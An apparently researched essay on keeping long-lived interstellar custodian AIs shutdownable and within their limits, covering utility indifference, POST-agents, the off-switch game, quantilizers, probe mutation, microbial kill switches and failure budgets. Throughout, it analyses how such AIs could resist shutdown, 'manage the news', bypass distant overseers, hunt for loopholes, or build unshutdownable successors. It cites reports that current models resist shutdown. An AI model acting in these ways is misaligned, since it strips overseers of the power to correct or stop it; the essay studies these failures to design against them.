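Soares and colleagues examine a technique called utility indifference, adapted from work by their co-author Stuart Armstrong, which keeps adjusting the reward. In their model, the AI takes a first action *a*, someone either presses the button or doesn't, and the AI then takes a second action. U<sub>N</sub> measures success at the ordinary goal and U<sub>S</sub> measures success at shutting down. The AI's overall score is:

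- U<sub>N</sub>, if nobody presses the button
- U<sub>S</sub> + f(*a*), if someone presses it

where f(*a*) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; *a*], and E stands for the expected value. The U<sub>N</sub> term pays the AI for everything it would have achieved if nobody had pressed the button. Subtracting the U<sub>S</sub> term takes away whatever it expects to score by shutting down. The AI therefore expects the same total in both cases.

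Soares and colleagues prove that this AI shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't accept even a tiny loss to make a press more or less likely. Unfortunately, they also prove that it won't accept even a tiny loss to make sure its successors can be shut down.

Suppose a custodian is building a successor to run a mine. The mine's output is worth 100, or 99.99 if the successor carries a receiver for shutdown orders. Without the receiver, the mine will keep running after an order to stop, which is worth −1,000 under U<sub>S</sub>.

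| | With a receiver | Without a receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score if no order comes | 99.99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score if an order comes | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation, f(*a*) | 99.99 | 1,100 |
| Total if an order comes | 99.99 | 100 |

The custodian leaves the receiver out to save 0.01. Making the shutdown failure a million times worse would not change that choice, because the compensation would rise to match. This flaw might be tolerable in an AI that runs on one computer and builds nothing, but a custodian has to build successors, since it must replace its own processors and may need local AIs to run distant equipment.

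Utility indifference can also make an AI stop guarding its territory. The AI plans as if nobody will press the shutdown button, which gives it a reason to "manage the news". Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Because the AI assumes no press, its expected score rises to 10. A custodian could similarly arrange to shut itself down whenever it met a rival it couldn't beat, which would leave the territory unguarded against that rival.

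Researchers have made some progress since 2015. *Human Control* (2023) reports that no algorithm had yet met all the conditions, but that a variant called causal indifference gives an AI a reason to stay ready for shutdown and to avoid building successors that resist it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that it meets every condition except the one on successors, and adds an extension for that. A deeper difficulty, Soares and colleagues note, is that nobody has said how many resources an AI should devote to keeping its successors obedient. Without a limit, a custodian might use up its territory repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

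### An AI that doesn't care when it stops

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an AI that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they have to sacrifice something to do so. One theorem shows that more patient agents will sacrifice more to interfere. This is especially awkward for custodians, which must be extremely patient because they have to value results a thousand years away.

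Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a solution based on "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is a complete course of events, and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST-agent can prefer one trajectory to another if both end in shutdown at the same time, but it has no preference between trajectories that end at different times.

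In Thornley's example, an AI cares only about making paperclips, and people want to shut it down. It can resist by giving up one paperclip, which would make an early shutdown much less likely.

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

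An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A POST-agent compares the choices within each column. It allows shutdown, because that gives it one more paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late.

Thornley proves that POST, together with several other conditions, produces an AI that never delays or hastens its own shutdown if doing so would use up resources it could have put towards its goals. Thornley assumes that training can instil POST, that competent agents meet the other conditions anyway, and that resisting shutdown nearly always uses up such resources. An AI might still resist by accident, for example by building a factory on top of its own shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. A custodian should therefore have several receivers in different places.

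In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can instil POST. They trained small game-playing agents to collect coins on grids of up to five squares by five, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. They also trained a language model on written versions of the same choice. An agent's reward fell if it kept choosing the same game length. In situations they hadn't trained on, the language model collected the most valuable coins available for whichever length it chose. It also scored 0.96 for choosing evenly between lengths, where 1 is a perfectly even split between two. The game-playing agents scored about 0.75 for both coin collection and evenness. These results are encouraging, but the tasks were far simpler than governing a star system.

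Thorstad objects that POST makes an AI less useful. A POST-agent chooses the short game about half the time, even when it could collect far more coins in a longer one. This loss matters less for a custodian, whose designers would gladly give up some performance for an AI with no preference for prolonging its own rule.

### What a POST custodian might still do

Thornley expects successors to be a manageable problem. If a POST-agent copies itself exactly, the copies will be POST-agents too, though a long-lived custodian would also have to guard against copying errors. To build a successor with different preferences, the agent would probably have to train one, and would then risk losing control of it. Thornley adds that people could watch for such attempts, but they would learn of an attempt at another star years too late to stop it.

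Managing the news is a risk here too. Thornley gives an example in which an AI can build a robot that will later resist shutdown on its behalf if a coin lands heads. Building the robot raises the AI's expected score given a late shutdown from 2.5 to about 3.3 and doesn't change its score given an early shutdown, so a POST-agent builds it. Thornley thinks this is unlikely to matter in practice, because building such a robot takes resources that the AI could have used for its goals. But a custodian builds robots as part of its job, and adding one instruction to a robot it needs anyway might take almost no extra resources.

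POST-agents can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an AI that wants to increase its user's bank balance can earn $1 legally or steal $2. Stealing makes early shutdown very likely, which would lose the user a further $100, but the AI steals anyway because it ignores how its choices affect the time of shutdown. Thornley proposes shutting the AI down, correcting its preferences and trying again. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but if a custodian were 100 light years away, people would learn of a reckless act a century after it happened, and their correction would take another century to arrive.

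Designers would also have to define shutdown carefully. Thornley suggests defining it as the receipt of a specific signal, so that the AI still tries to avoid accidents. A custodian with that definition could dodge a comet and still obey an order to stop. But it might try to avoid a tripwire that cut its power without sending the signal, as it would any other accident. Every automatic shutdown would therefore have to send the same signal as an order from home.

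### Five values in strict order

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, starts from a proof that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every situation. The situations include ones where the AI can tamper with its own reward, or where the reward wrongly scores a disaster as a success. Nayebi's AI has five separate values instead:

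1. Defer to people.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

Nayebi adds these together with weights far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for disobedience or a lie. This works only because the reward for the task has an upper limit.

For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy is to wait for approval, leave the off switch alone, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and only then do the task as well as possible. For a series of decisions, Nayebi proves an upper bound on the chance that the AI ever breaks the safety rules, even if it has learned the values imperfectly and plans imperfectly.

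That bound becomes useless over a custodian's lifetime. It includes the multiplier (1 − γ<sup>−T</sup>)/(1 − γ<sup>−1</sup>), where *T* is the number of decisions and γ, which is less than 1, is how much the AI values the next round relative to the present one. If γ is 0.99, the multiplier reaches about 2.3 million after 1,000 decisions, which is less than three years at one a day. To keep the bound on failure below 1%, the rest of the formula, which depends on the AI's errors, would have to stay below about four in a billion. The true chance of failure might be much lower than the bound, but the proof would not show it.

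Nayebi assumes that designers would hard-wire the five values and ensure that every successor inherits them word for word. Utility indifference does not ensure this inheritance. At another star, however, the custodian would have to hard-wire the values into its successors itself. Deference offers some protection, because the custodian would have to ask before building a successor, and people at home could examine the plans. But Nayebi proves that no general procedure can tell, for every possible AI and environment, whether the AI will ever break the rules. People can still prove things about particular simple designs, and Nayebi shows that checking an AI over a limited number of steps is practical.

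Nayebi's AI would defer at any distance, because its reward for waiting doesn't depend on the length of the wait. A custodian 100 light years from home would therefore wait 200 years for permission even to replace a pump. Its mandate would need to authorize routine work in advance and require permission only for acts such as building successors or raising a cap.

### The off-switch game at a distance

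In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) try to give an AI its own reason to accept an off switch. Their robot's goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but it is uncertain what those are. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the human to decide. If the human always allows good acts and blocks bad ones, proposing is never worse than acting at once, and it is strictly better when the robot believes the act could be good or bad.

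Suppose a robot is considering an act that is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the robot asks a human first, the human blocks the act when it is worth −10, so asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7.

This game has no penalty for waiting, but a custodian may lose a great deal by waiting. With a penalty of 0.02 for each year of waiting, the result depends on distance.

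| Distance from home | Wait for an answer | Value of asking | Value of acting at once | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 light years | 8.6 years | 6.83 | 4 | Asks |
| 50 light years | 100 years | 5 | 4 | Asks |
| 75 light years | 150 years | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 100 light years | 200 years | 3 | 4 | Acts |

The same well-intentioned AI accepts oversight at Alpha Centauri but bypasses it at 100 light years. The exact boundary depends on invented numbers, but there is a boundary somewhere whenever each year of waiting loses the same amount of value. Acts that can wait are easier to control because the AI will ask for permission from farther away. If waiting lost only 0.001 in value a year, as it might for an extra copy that nobody urgently needed, the AI would ask from up to 1,500 light years away.

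The more mistakes people at home make, the shorter the distance at which the AI stops asking them. If they gave the right answer 90% of the time, the AI would stop asking beyond 50 light years. At 80% the limit would be 25 light years, and at 70% the AI would have no reason to ask at any distance. People judging a situation from a decades-old report may well make more mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that if people sometimes choose badly, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

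A custodian may become more certain as it gains experience. If it became 95% sure the act was good, acting would be worth 9 and asking 9.5, and with perfect answers from home it would stop asking once it was more than 12.5 light years away. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies players who see different things, as a custodian and the people at home always would. Letting them exchange a limited number of possible messages can make the AI defer less.

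Thorstad offers a different reason to expect obedience. An AI that cares about people should take a request to stop seriously, because the request is evidence that continuing is dangerous. But this evidence is weaker when the AI is far away, because it can reason that whoever sent the order had not seen the last century of its reports.

A lock can help by removing the option of acting alone. At 100 light years, asking is worth 3 and doing nothing is worth 0, so a custodian that cannot act without a code from home will ask for one. It would still ask at distances of up to 175 light years. A lock and a willingness to ask work better together, because the lock makes asking the best remaining choice, and an AI content to ask has less reason to break the lock.

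### Doing a job well enough

*Bounded optimisation* means designing an AI to do a task well enough within limits instead of pushing its goal as far as it can. For example, a custodian that only needs a 99% chance of detecting a rival can stop building telescopes once it reaches that level, while one that maximises its chance always has a reason to build another.

Low-impact measures do this by penalising side effects. Nayebi's value of avoiding irreversible effects uses attainable utility preservation, which measures how much an act would change the AI's ability to achieve a range of other goals. The penalty is the average size of those changes, whether the ability rises or falls, so gaining power counts against a custodian even if it doesn't plan to use that power. Suppose a new mine would raise the custodian's chance of being able to build a second station from 0.1 to 0.5, and its chance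 of being able to launch a probe from 0 to 0.2. If the mine left two other abilities unchanged, the penalty would be (0.4 + 0.2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.15.

How large a custodian's impact appears depends on what it is compared with. If the custodian compares each act with doing nothing, stopping a rival counts as a large impact, because the rival would otherwise have taken over. If it compares the future with the present, it may try to prevent all change, including the arrival of its beneficiaries. It could also grow in small steps. An industry that expands by 1% a year changes little in any one year, but after 1,000 years it is about 21,000 times as large. A custodian should therefore measure its growth against the station's size on arrival, and the mandate should state separately which changes to the territory the custodian must prevent.

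Another approach is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor (2016) proposed in *Quantilizers*. Designers start with the acts a trusted operator might choose and the probability of each. The AI ranks these acts by how well they would achieve its goal, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random. With *q* = 0.01, it chooses from the top 1%.

A quantilizer limits expected harm because it can make any act at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was for the trusted operator. If the operator's acts cause an expected one-billionth of a serious harm per decision, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 causes at most 100 times that, or 10<sup>−7</sup>. Over 1,000 years of daily decisions, one custodian would cause at most 0.04 expected harms, and a fleet of 300 at most 11. Over a million years, one custodian could cause up to about 37. Even an AI that didn't optimise at all, with *q* = 1, could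 cause about 0.37 over that time, so for very long missions the designers would have to make the original range of acts safer.

These totals assume that each harm comes from a single decision. A harm that takes five steps could become up to 100<sup>5</sup>, or 10 billion, times as likely, because the quantilizer can favour the dangerous choice at every step. Gradually becoming a ruler is a harm of this kind. Designers could have the AI quantilize over plans for a whole century instead of daily acts, but they would need a range of safe plans to start from, which would be hard to find because nobody has ever run a station at another star.

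### Whom to obey when nobody is left

All these designs assume that somebody is there to press the button or answer a question. Even a corrigible custodian could rule its system by default, without ever resisting an order, if its founders and the institutions that replaced them are gone.

Requiring certificates from several bodies, as proposed earlier, avoids two problems while enough of those bodies survive. The custodian doesn't have to interpret the wishes of founders who can't contradict it, and it doesn't give the territory to the first visitor by obeying whoever is present. When too few of the bodies survive, the custodian should have less authority rather than more, and should treat silence as a refusal.

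An AI that only wanted to help wouldn't decide by itself to hold back when nobody answers. In the off-switch game, asking loses its value if nobody will ever answer, while acting is still worth 4, so the AI would keep acting on its own judgement indefinitely. Designers would have to add a separate rule requiring restraint during silence and back it up with tripwires that remove the power to build or use force.

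### Obedience or good values

The rival view is that designers should give a custodian good values and worry less about obedience. An obedient custodian is only as good as whoever controls it, and a small group with the right keys could order it to drive out settlers. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, since an AI can accept every correction and still do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. A superintelligent custodian might think that people at home, with their old news and short lives, are in much the same position as the toddler.

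A custodian that overrules people whenever it thinks it knows better is in effect a sovereign, however kind it may be. Nobody knows how to confirm that an AI's values are good enough to need no correction, and a mistake that looked small at launch could shape a star system for thousands of years. Good values might also lead the custodian to take on more work, because a larger station could always do more good.

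A compromise is to let the custodian refuse an order to act but never an order to stop. It could decline to fire on settlers, but it would have to accept dormancy even if it thought that was a mistake. This prevents the worst thing an obedient machine could do for a tyrant without giving the machine a reason to rule. The compromise does not protect the settlers completely, because a tyrant could still order the custodian to shut down and then send warships.

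*Absolutist AI* (2023) suggests how such an AI might reason. It would prefer that nobody pressed its shutdown button, but it would recognise absolute duties not to interfere with the button and to comply if someone pressed it. Designers therefore wouldn't have to balance its rewards. The paper concedes that the AI would have a motive to look for loopholes in those duties, and a custodian would have centuries to search for them.

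### Evidence from current AI systems

Current AI systems offer limited evidence about how a custodian would behave. According to Thorstad, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) found that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations. Thorstad considers the existing evidence too limited to predict what future systems would do if a catastrophe were at stake.

Cullen and colleagues think today's agents are too weak for such resistance to be an immediate threat. That reasoning would not apply to a custodian, which has to be capable enough to run a star system alone.

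Even rare disobedience would add up over a custodian's lifetime. Suppose a custodian is tempted once a year to cheat on its limits and gives in 1% of the time. It would have a 37% chance of lasting 100 years without cheating and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. This assumes the temptations are independent. In practice, a custodian that found a reason to cheat once might keep using it, and one that had resisted for a century might be more reliable than average.

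Wider testing may help, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any record of an AI agent at work into a shutdown test. But an AI that stops when a nearby engineer tells it to may behave differently when the order is a century old and the people who sent it are probably dead.

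## Making the limits last and checking them before launch

An AI that accepts its limits at launch also has to keep them through centuries of copying and repair. Its software could pick up errors, and its workshop could make each new part slightly worse than the last. A reviewer has to judge both risks before launch.

### Mutation and checksums

In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that no cautious civilisation would build self-replicating probes, because a copying error might remove a probe's limit on reproduction and its descendants could then turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. Keith Wiley points out in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* that the physicist Frank Tipler had already answered this fear in the paper Sagan and Newman were criticising. Tipler accepted that probes could mutate but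 thought engineers could make any mutant fail at birth, for which, in Wiley's account, "a simple checksum might suffice".

A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a program. A new probe would calculate the checksum of its own program, compare it with the correct value, and not start if they differed. With a good 256-bit checksum, a random change to the program has a 1 in 2<sup>256</sup> (about 1 in 10<sup>77</sup>) chance of leaving the checksum the same. Even if errors corrupted 100 billion copies, the expected number that passed the check would be about 10<sup>−66</sup>.

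The equipment that compares the numbers is far less reliable than this. Suppose one copy in a million contains an error, and one comparator in a million is stuck on "pass". Then one copy in 10<sup>12</sup> would start with a corrupted program, or an average of 0.1 in 100 billion copies. Adding a second comparator of a different design would reduce this risk, but using a longer checksum would not.

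Wiley also compares mutant probes with cancer. A human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times the number of copies needed to explore the galaxy, and many people never get cancer. Wiley therefore puts the risk of a runaway anywhere in the galaxy at about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer, even before engineers try to improve on biology. The estimate holds only if building a probe is no more error-prone than dividing a cell, which is far from obvious. Unlike a cancer, which usually dies with its host, a runaway probe could also keep spreading.

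A checksum protects only against accidental changes, since a custodian that deliberately changes its program can also calculate a new checksum. A digital signature from home is harder to get around, but the custodian could still build a successor that doesn't check signatures. Both methods would also preserve any mistake in the program at launch.

### How long goals could stay the same

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that digital error correction could keep an AI's goals stable for very long periods. A rough calculation supports this for storage. Suppose a custodian keeps five copies of its program and mandate, each 10<sup>15</sup> bits long (about 125 terabytes), and once a year resets every bit to the majority value across the copies. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping each year, the chance that at least three of the five copies of a given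 bit flip is about 10 × (10<sup>−9</sup>)<sup>3</sup> = 10<sup>−26</sup>. Over a million years, the chance of losing any bit is about 10<sup>−26</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>6</sup> = 10<sup>−5</sup>, or 1 in 100,000.

This assumes independent errors, and it covers only the stored text. A custodian could keep the phrase "recognised beneficiaries" intact for a million years and still change who it thinks the phrase includes. Designers can reduce this risk by having the custodian check signatures instead of interpreting descriptions, as suggested earlier. Error correction also preserves a tyrant's mandate as reliably as a fair one.

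### Errors in the machinery

Axel Kowald's *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* describes a kind of decay that a checksum can't detect. Machines cut, weld and weigh with limited accuracy, so the machines they build may be less accurate still. Over generations, this can continue until copying fails, "without a single bit being changed" in the computers. Biologists call this an error catastrophe. They studied it in ribosomes because these make a cell's proteins, including the ones in new ribosomes.

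Kowald illustrates the problem with a toy model in which a probe's level of function after *n* generations is S(n) = q<sup>n</sup>, where *q* is the share that survives each round of copying. Making a copy takes time T(n) = k/(S(n) − S<sub>d</sub>), where *k* sets the overall speed and S<sub>d</sub> is the level at which copying stops. Kowald assumes a 5% loss per generation and a stopping level of 10%. The first generation takes 500 years to copy itself, and the line dies out after 45 generations. If probes travel at 1% of the speed of light between stars five light years apart, they cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in 114,000, and they never reach 225.

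The collapse is avoidable, because above a critical level of copying accuracy, errors settle at a stable rate, as they do in living cells. Kowald expects builders to choose a lower accuracy because precise copying is slower and they want results within their own lifetimes. A custodian's designers should choose accuracy over speed.

A custodian that never copies itself would face the same problem, because its workshop has to make its own parts. If the workshop rebuilt its tools every 50 years and lost 5% of their function each time, it would be down to 36% of its original function after 1,000 years and stop working after 2,250.

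Whether this decay limits copying depends on which part fails first. Suppose the device that enforces the cap loses 10% of its remaining function each generation and fails when only 10% of its original function is left. It would stop working after 22 generations, while the rest of the machine could go on copying for about 20 more. If each machine made one copy per generation, a single machine without a working limiter could turn into about a million. Machines whose limiters failed early would also leave the most descendants, so the faulty design would become the most common.

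The remedy is to make copying impossible without a working limiter. Many lorries have parking brakes that air pressure keeps released, so a leak stops the lorry. In the same way, the slow assembler could run only while it received a signal from the limiter. If the limiter wore out, the copying would stop rather than continue without a cap.

In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery answers the fears of Sagan and Newman and of Kowald. Several layers of error-correcting code would protect the software, backed by a generation limit, and precise measurement and calibration would protect the manufacturing. Calibration lets the workshop compare each part with a fixed standard instead of with the last part it made. The standard could be the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same at every star. Limiting the number of generations also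 helps, since a machine in Kowald's model would still have 77% of its original function after five generations.

### When mutants prey on the originals

A mutant probe could treat the original probes as raw material. Chyba and Hand suggested in 2005 that such predators would prevent self-replicating probes from spreading through the galaxy. Wiley replies that predators must also stop to build copies, so they can't catch up with probes that are already moving away from them. They could keep the originals out of the region behind them, which Wiley calls a predator shadow, but not out of the whole galaxy.

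Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, reach a more worrying result for custodians. Their model follows the number of original probes, *x*, and the number of mutants, *y*:

- dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx
- dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

Here α is the growth rate of the originals, β their losses to mutants, and B the rate at which they turn into mutants. The mutants gain δ from eating originals, die at rate γ, and grow at rate A by mining ordinary rock and metal.

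In the standard predator-prey model, which leaves out A and B, the two populations rise and fall in turn because predators starve when prey becomes scarce. Mutant probes wouldn't starve, since they could mine asteroids like any other probe. If A is greater than γ, the mutants keep multiplying, and once *y* exceeds (α − B)/β, the originals decline towards extinction. The mutants then spread about as fast as the originals would have.

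Ellery expects cycles instead, with a period of 2π times the square root of the product of the two replication times. If both kinds of probe took 1,000 years to copy themselves, each cycle would last about 6,300 years. That formula comes from the standard model, so it has the weakness that Chen and colleagues identified. If they are right, a network of custodians could look healthy from a distance after mutants had replaced every station that followed the mandate. Inspectors would therefore have to count the stations and check whether they still follow the mandate.

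Chen and colleagues also advise against a "kill" code that shuts a probe down when it no longer recognises the originals as its own kind. A single mutation might break both the code and the recognition, and produce predators that eat only the originals. Chen and colleagues want to keep the probes spreading, while a cap is meant to limit them, but designers of custodian probes have their own reason to avoid tying the kill code to recognition. They could trigger it with something else, such as a failed signature check. A small fleet that cannot copy itself avoids the problem.

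### What happened to limits on microbes

Engineered microbes offer some evidence because biologists have tested limits on them across billions of copies. One limit is a kill switch, a set of genes that destroys the cell in response to a signal. Another is dependence on a nutrient, as in the gut bacterium that needs thymidine.

Genetic kill switches tend to disappear because they burden the cell. As *Genetically stable kill-switch using "demon and angel" expression construct of essential genes* (2024) explains, a switch leaks a little toxin even when it is off. Cells that lose the switch therefore grow faster and take over. A cap that slows a custodian's work could similarly favor custodians that lose the cap, but only if custodians copy themselves and the copies vary.

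Rottinghaus, Ferreiro and colleagues (2022), in *Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for engineered microbes*, built a switch that makes gut bacteria cut up their own DNA when exposed to a certain drug. The simplest versions left between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 cells alive, and the survivors began to repopulate the culture within an hour. Most of the survivors had a mutation in the genes for the cutting enzyme. Four copies of those genes reduced survival tenfold, but the guide molecules, which direct the enzyme to its target, became the weak point. With four copies and two guides, fewer than 1 in about 400 million cells survived. A later version still worked after 28 days, or 224 generations.

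The bacteria could also lose the loop of DNA that carried part of the switch. To prevent this, Rottinghaus and colleagues took a gene that the cell needs to make proteins and moved it onto the same loop, so a cell that lost the loop would die. A custodian's designers could likewise build the limiter into a part the assembler can't work without.

Making an organism depend on a nutrient contains it better if the nutrient doesn't exist in nature. Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues (2015), in *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, redesigned essential enzymes in *E. coli* so that they needed a synthetic amino acid. Over 14 days, they found no escapees in a test that could detect one in about 450 billion cells. Bacteria that depended on natural nutrients could live on the remains of dead bacteria. Similarly, a vitamin part doesn't limit the custodian if it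 can salvage the part from an old station.

| Safeguard | Cells that escaped or survived |
|---|---|
| Simple kill switch (Rottinghaus and colleagues) | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Kill switch with backup parts (Rottinghaus and colleagues) | fewer than 1 in about 400 million |
| Dependence on a natural nutrient (Mandell and colleagues) | about 1 in 110 million |
| Dependence on a synthetic nutrient (Mandell and colleagues) | none found; the limit of detection was about 1 in 450 billion |

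These figures aren't strictly comparable, because biologists have no standard way to measure escape, as *Towards the development of a CRISPR-Cas9 based kill switch for Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (2026) notes. Escape rates also depend heavily on how the nutrient dependence works. *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* (2015) describes a strain that makes the antidote to its own poison only when it has a synthetic amino acid. This combines a nutrient dependence with a kill switch, and one cell escaped for every 71,000 divisions.

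Two locks can also fail for the same reason. An earlier strain that Mandell and colleagues built had two enzymes that needed the synthetic nutrient, but cells that lost a single protein, Lon, could survive without the nutrient. Lon normally breaks down badly folded proteins, so in its absence poorly made versions of the enzymes lasted long enough to keep the cell alive. The final strains needed a further change to prevent this.

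Backups can also fail together. Lamb and colleagues (2025), in *Secure biosystems design in Saccharomyces cerevisiae establishes effective biocontainment strategies*, tested yeast with one or several copies of a kill switch. According to Bisson (2025), in *Biocontainment efficacy redefined*, cells sometimes escaped when one copy mutated and then overwrote the others. The same could happen to a custodian if its repair software overwrote good copies of the mandate with a corrupted one.

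A limit can weaken even if it is never broken. In *Synthetic auxotrophy remains stable after continuous evolution*, Kunjapur, Napolitano and colleagues grew three populations of nutrient-dependent bacteria for 100 days while steadily reducing the nutrient. None evolved to live without it, but they came to need only a tenth as much. Similarly, if a custodian learned to build copies with a tenth of the usual vitamin parts, a stock meant for ten copies would be enough for 100.

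The main weakness of the comparison is that microbes escape by chance. Billions vary at random, and the few that can survive take over. A custodian might not vary this way, but it could study its own locks and plan a way around them. Designers can therefore learn something from microbes about accidental failure and shared weaknesses, but very little about deliberate escape.

### A failure budget

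A low escape rate can still mean many escapes when the population is large. The US National Institutes of Health recommend that fewer than 1 in 10<sup>8</sup> engineered microbes survive outside containment. *Preparing synthetic biology for the world* (2013) calculates that a two-litre bottle can hold 100 billion cells, so this guideline would allow almost 1,000 survivors. *Engineering stringent genetic biocontainment of yeast with a protein stability switch* (2024) calls the threshold "clearly insufficient" for industry.

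Wiley estimates that the bottle holds about as many cells as the galaxy has stars. If people put one custodian at each star under the same guideline, they could expect up to 1,000 rogue stations. If 0.1 expected failures meets Forethought's standard, the chance of each of 100 billion stations failing over its whole mission could be as high as 0.1/10<sup>11</sup> = 10<sup>−12</sup>, or one in a trillion.

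Showing this by trial alone would take an impractical number of tests. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level. The table applies this to three fleet sizes.

| Stations | Failure chance allowed for each | Complete missions without a failure needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 3,000 | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in a million | 3 million |
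| 100 billion | 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion |

Even the 450 billion cells in Mandell and colleagues' two-week test are less than a sixth of the number needed in the last row.

The budget is even harder to meet if the stations share a design. A 1% chance of a flaw that makes all 100 billion stations fail adds a billion expected failures. To stay within the budget, reviewers would have to be sure that the chance of such a flaw was below one in a trillion, and nobody can be that sure of an engineering argument. Even with only 300 stations, a 1% chance of a shared flaw adds three expected failures, which is too many. A reviewer who can't rule out a 1% chance of failure should approve at most ten stations, or require each station to be too weak for its failure to matter much.

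### What tests, proofs and trials can establish

Testing is good at finding common faults. A fault that appears in one run out of 1,000 has a 95% chance of showing up at least once in 3,000 runs. Testing can also find rare faults in small parts. If simulating a lock's lifetime took one second, a million computers could simulate three trillion lifetimes in about five weeks. They could not run that many simulations of a superintelligent AI operating for a thousand years. A simulation also contains only the events its builders thought of, and an AI that recognised it as a simulation might behave well for that reason.

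Testing safeguards separately takes far fewer trials, but it works only if they fail independently. If three independent safeguards each fail once in 10,000 missions, all three fail together once in 10<sup>12</sup>. Showing that they are this reliable would take about 30,000 trials of each. But a single cause that defeated all three once in a million missions, as the loss of Lon defeated two locks at once, would make the combined failure rate a million times the budget, and those trials would probably not reveal it.

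Formal verification covers every possible input, not just a sample. Engineers could prove that a lock never releases the assembler without a valid code, or that a counter never goes up. The proof holds only while the hardware matches the mathematical model, so it doesn't rule out a custodian rewiring the lock. Designers should therefore make as much as possible depend on a few small, sealed parts that they can prove correct. The proof then covers accidents inside those parts, and reviewers can concentrate on how hard the parts would be to bypass.

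Trials inside the solar system can test the physical equipment under realistic conditions. They are especially useful for finding Kowald's errors, because a workshop can rebuild its own tools many times in a few years. A loss of 0.1% per round would stop the workshop after about 2,300 rounds, but inspectors who can measure a loss that small would detect the decline before then. People could also delay messages by 8.6 years to imitate the distance to Alpha Centauri.

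Such trials can't establish reliability over the whole mission. If 100 stations ran for 50 years without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 5,000 per year. At that rate, a station would have a 45% chance of failing within 1,000 years. A trial near home also can't fully reproduce the most important condition, which is that the AI knows nobody can stop it. The trials would still be worth running, because a failure within those 50 years would be a strong reason to cancel the launch.

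### One design or ten

If all stations share one design, and that design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, there is a 1% chance of losing them all. With ten independent designs, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or 9.6%, but the chance that all ten are flawed falls to 10<sup>−20</sup>.

| Number of designs | Chance that at least one is flawed | Chance that all are flawed |
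|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 3% | 1 in a million |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 100 | 63% | 1 in 10<sup>200</sup> |

If each design runs an equal share of the stations, people should expect to lose 1% of them however many designs they use. Whether one design or several is better depends on how far the damage from one bad station can spread. Forethought worries about a rogue system that could destroy everything within reach. One flawed design would then be as bad as ten, so it makes sense to put all the effort into a single design. But if a flawed custodian can only misrule its own star, ten designs are much safer, because people would almost certainly keep most of the systems. Caps on copying and launching therefore make it safer to use several designs.

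The figure of 10<sup>−20</sup> is implausibly low. Ten teams from the same civilisation would probably use many of the same textbooks, chips and training data. If there were a 0.1% chance of a mistake that all ten shared, the chance of total loss would be about 0.1%. Reviewers would also have to divide their attention among ten designs. If thinner review raised each design's chance of a flaw from 1% to 3%, there would be a 26% chance that at least one was flawed, and the expected loss would triple.

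Three or four designs may be a reasonable compromise for a small fleet, since most of the protection against total loss comes from the first few designs. People could also launch the stations in batches, so that if a flaw appeared in the first ten, they could correct it before sending the rest.

### A checklist for the reviewer

1. Multiply the number of stations, including every copy they could make, by the failure chance that the evidence supports. Refuse the launch if the result is more than 0.1.
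2. Disconnect the limiter. The assembler should stop at once.
3. Corrupt the program and jam one comparator on "pass". The new machine should still refuse to start.
4. Damage one backup of the mandate, and confirm that the repair software can't copy the damage to the others.
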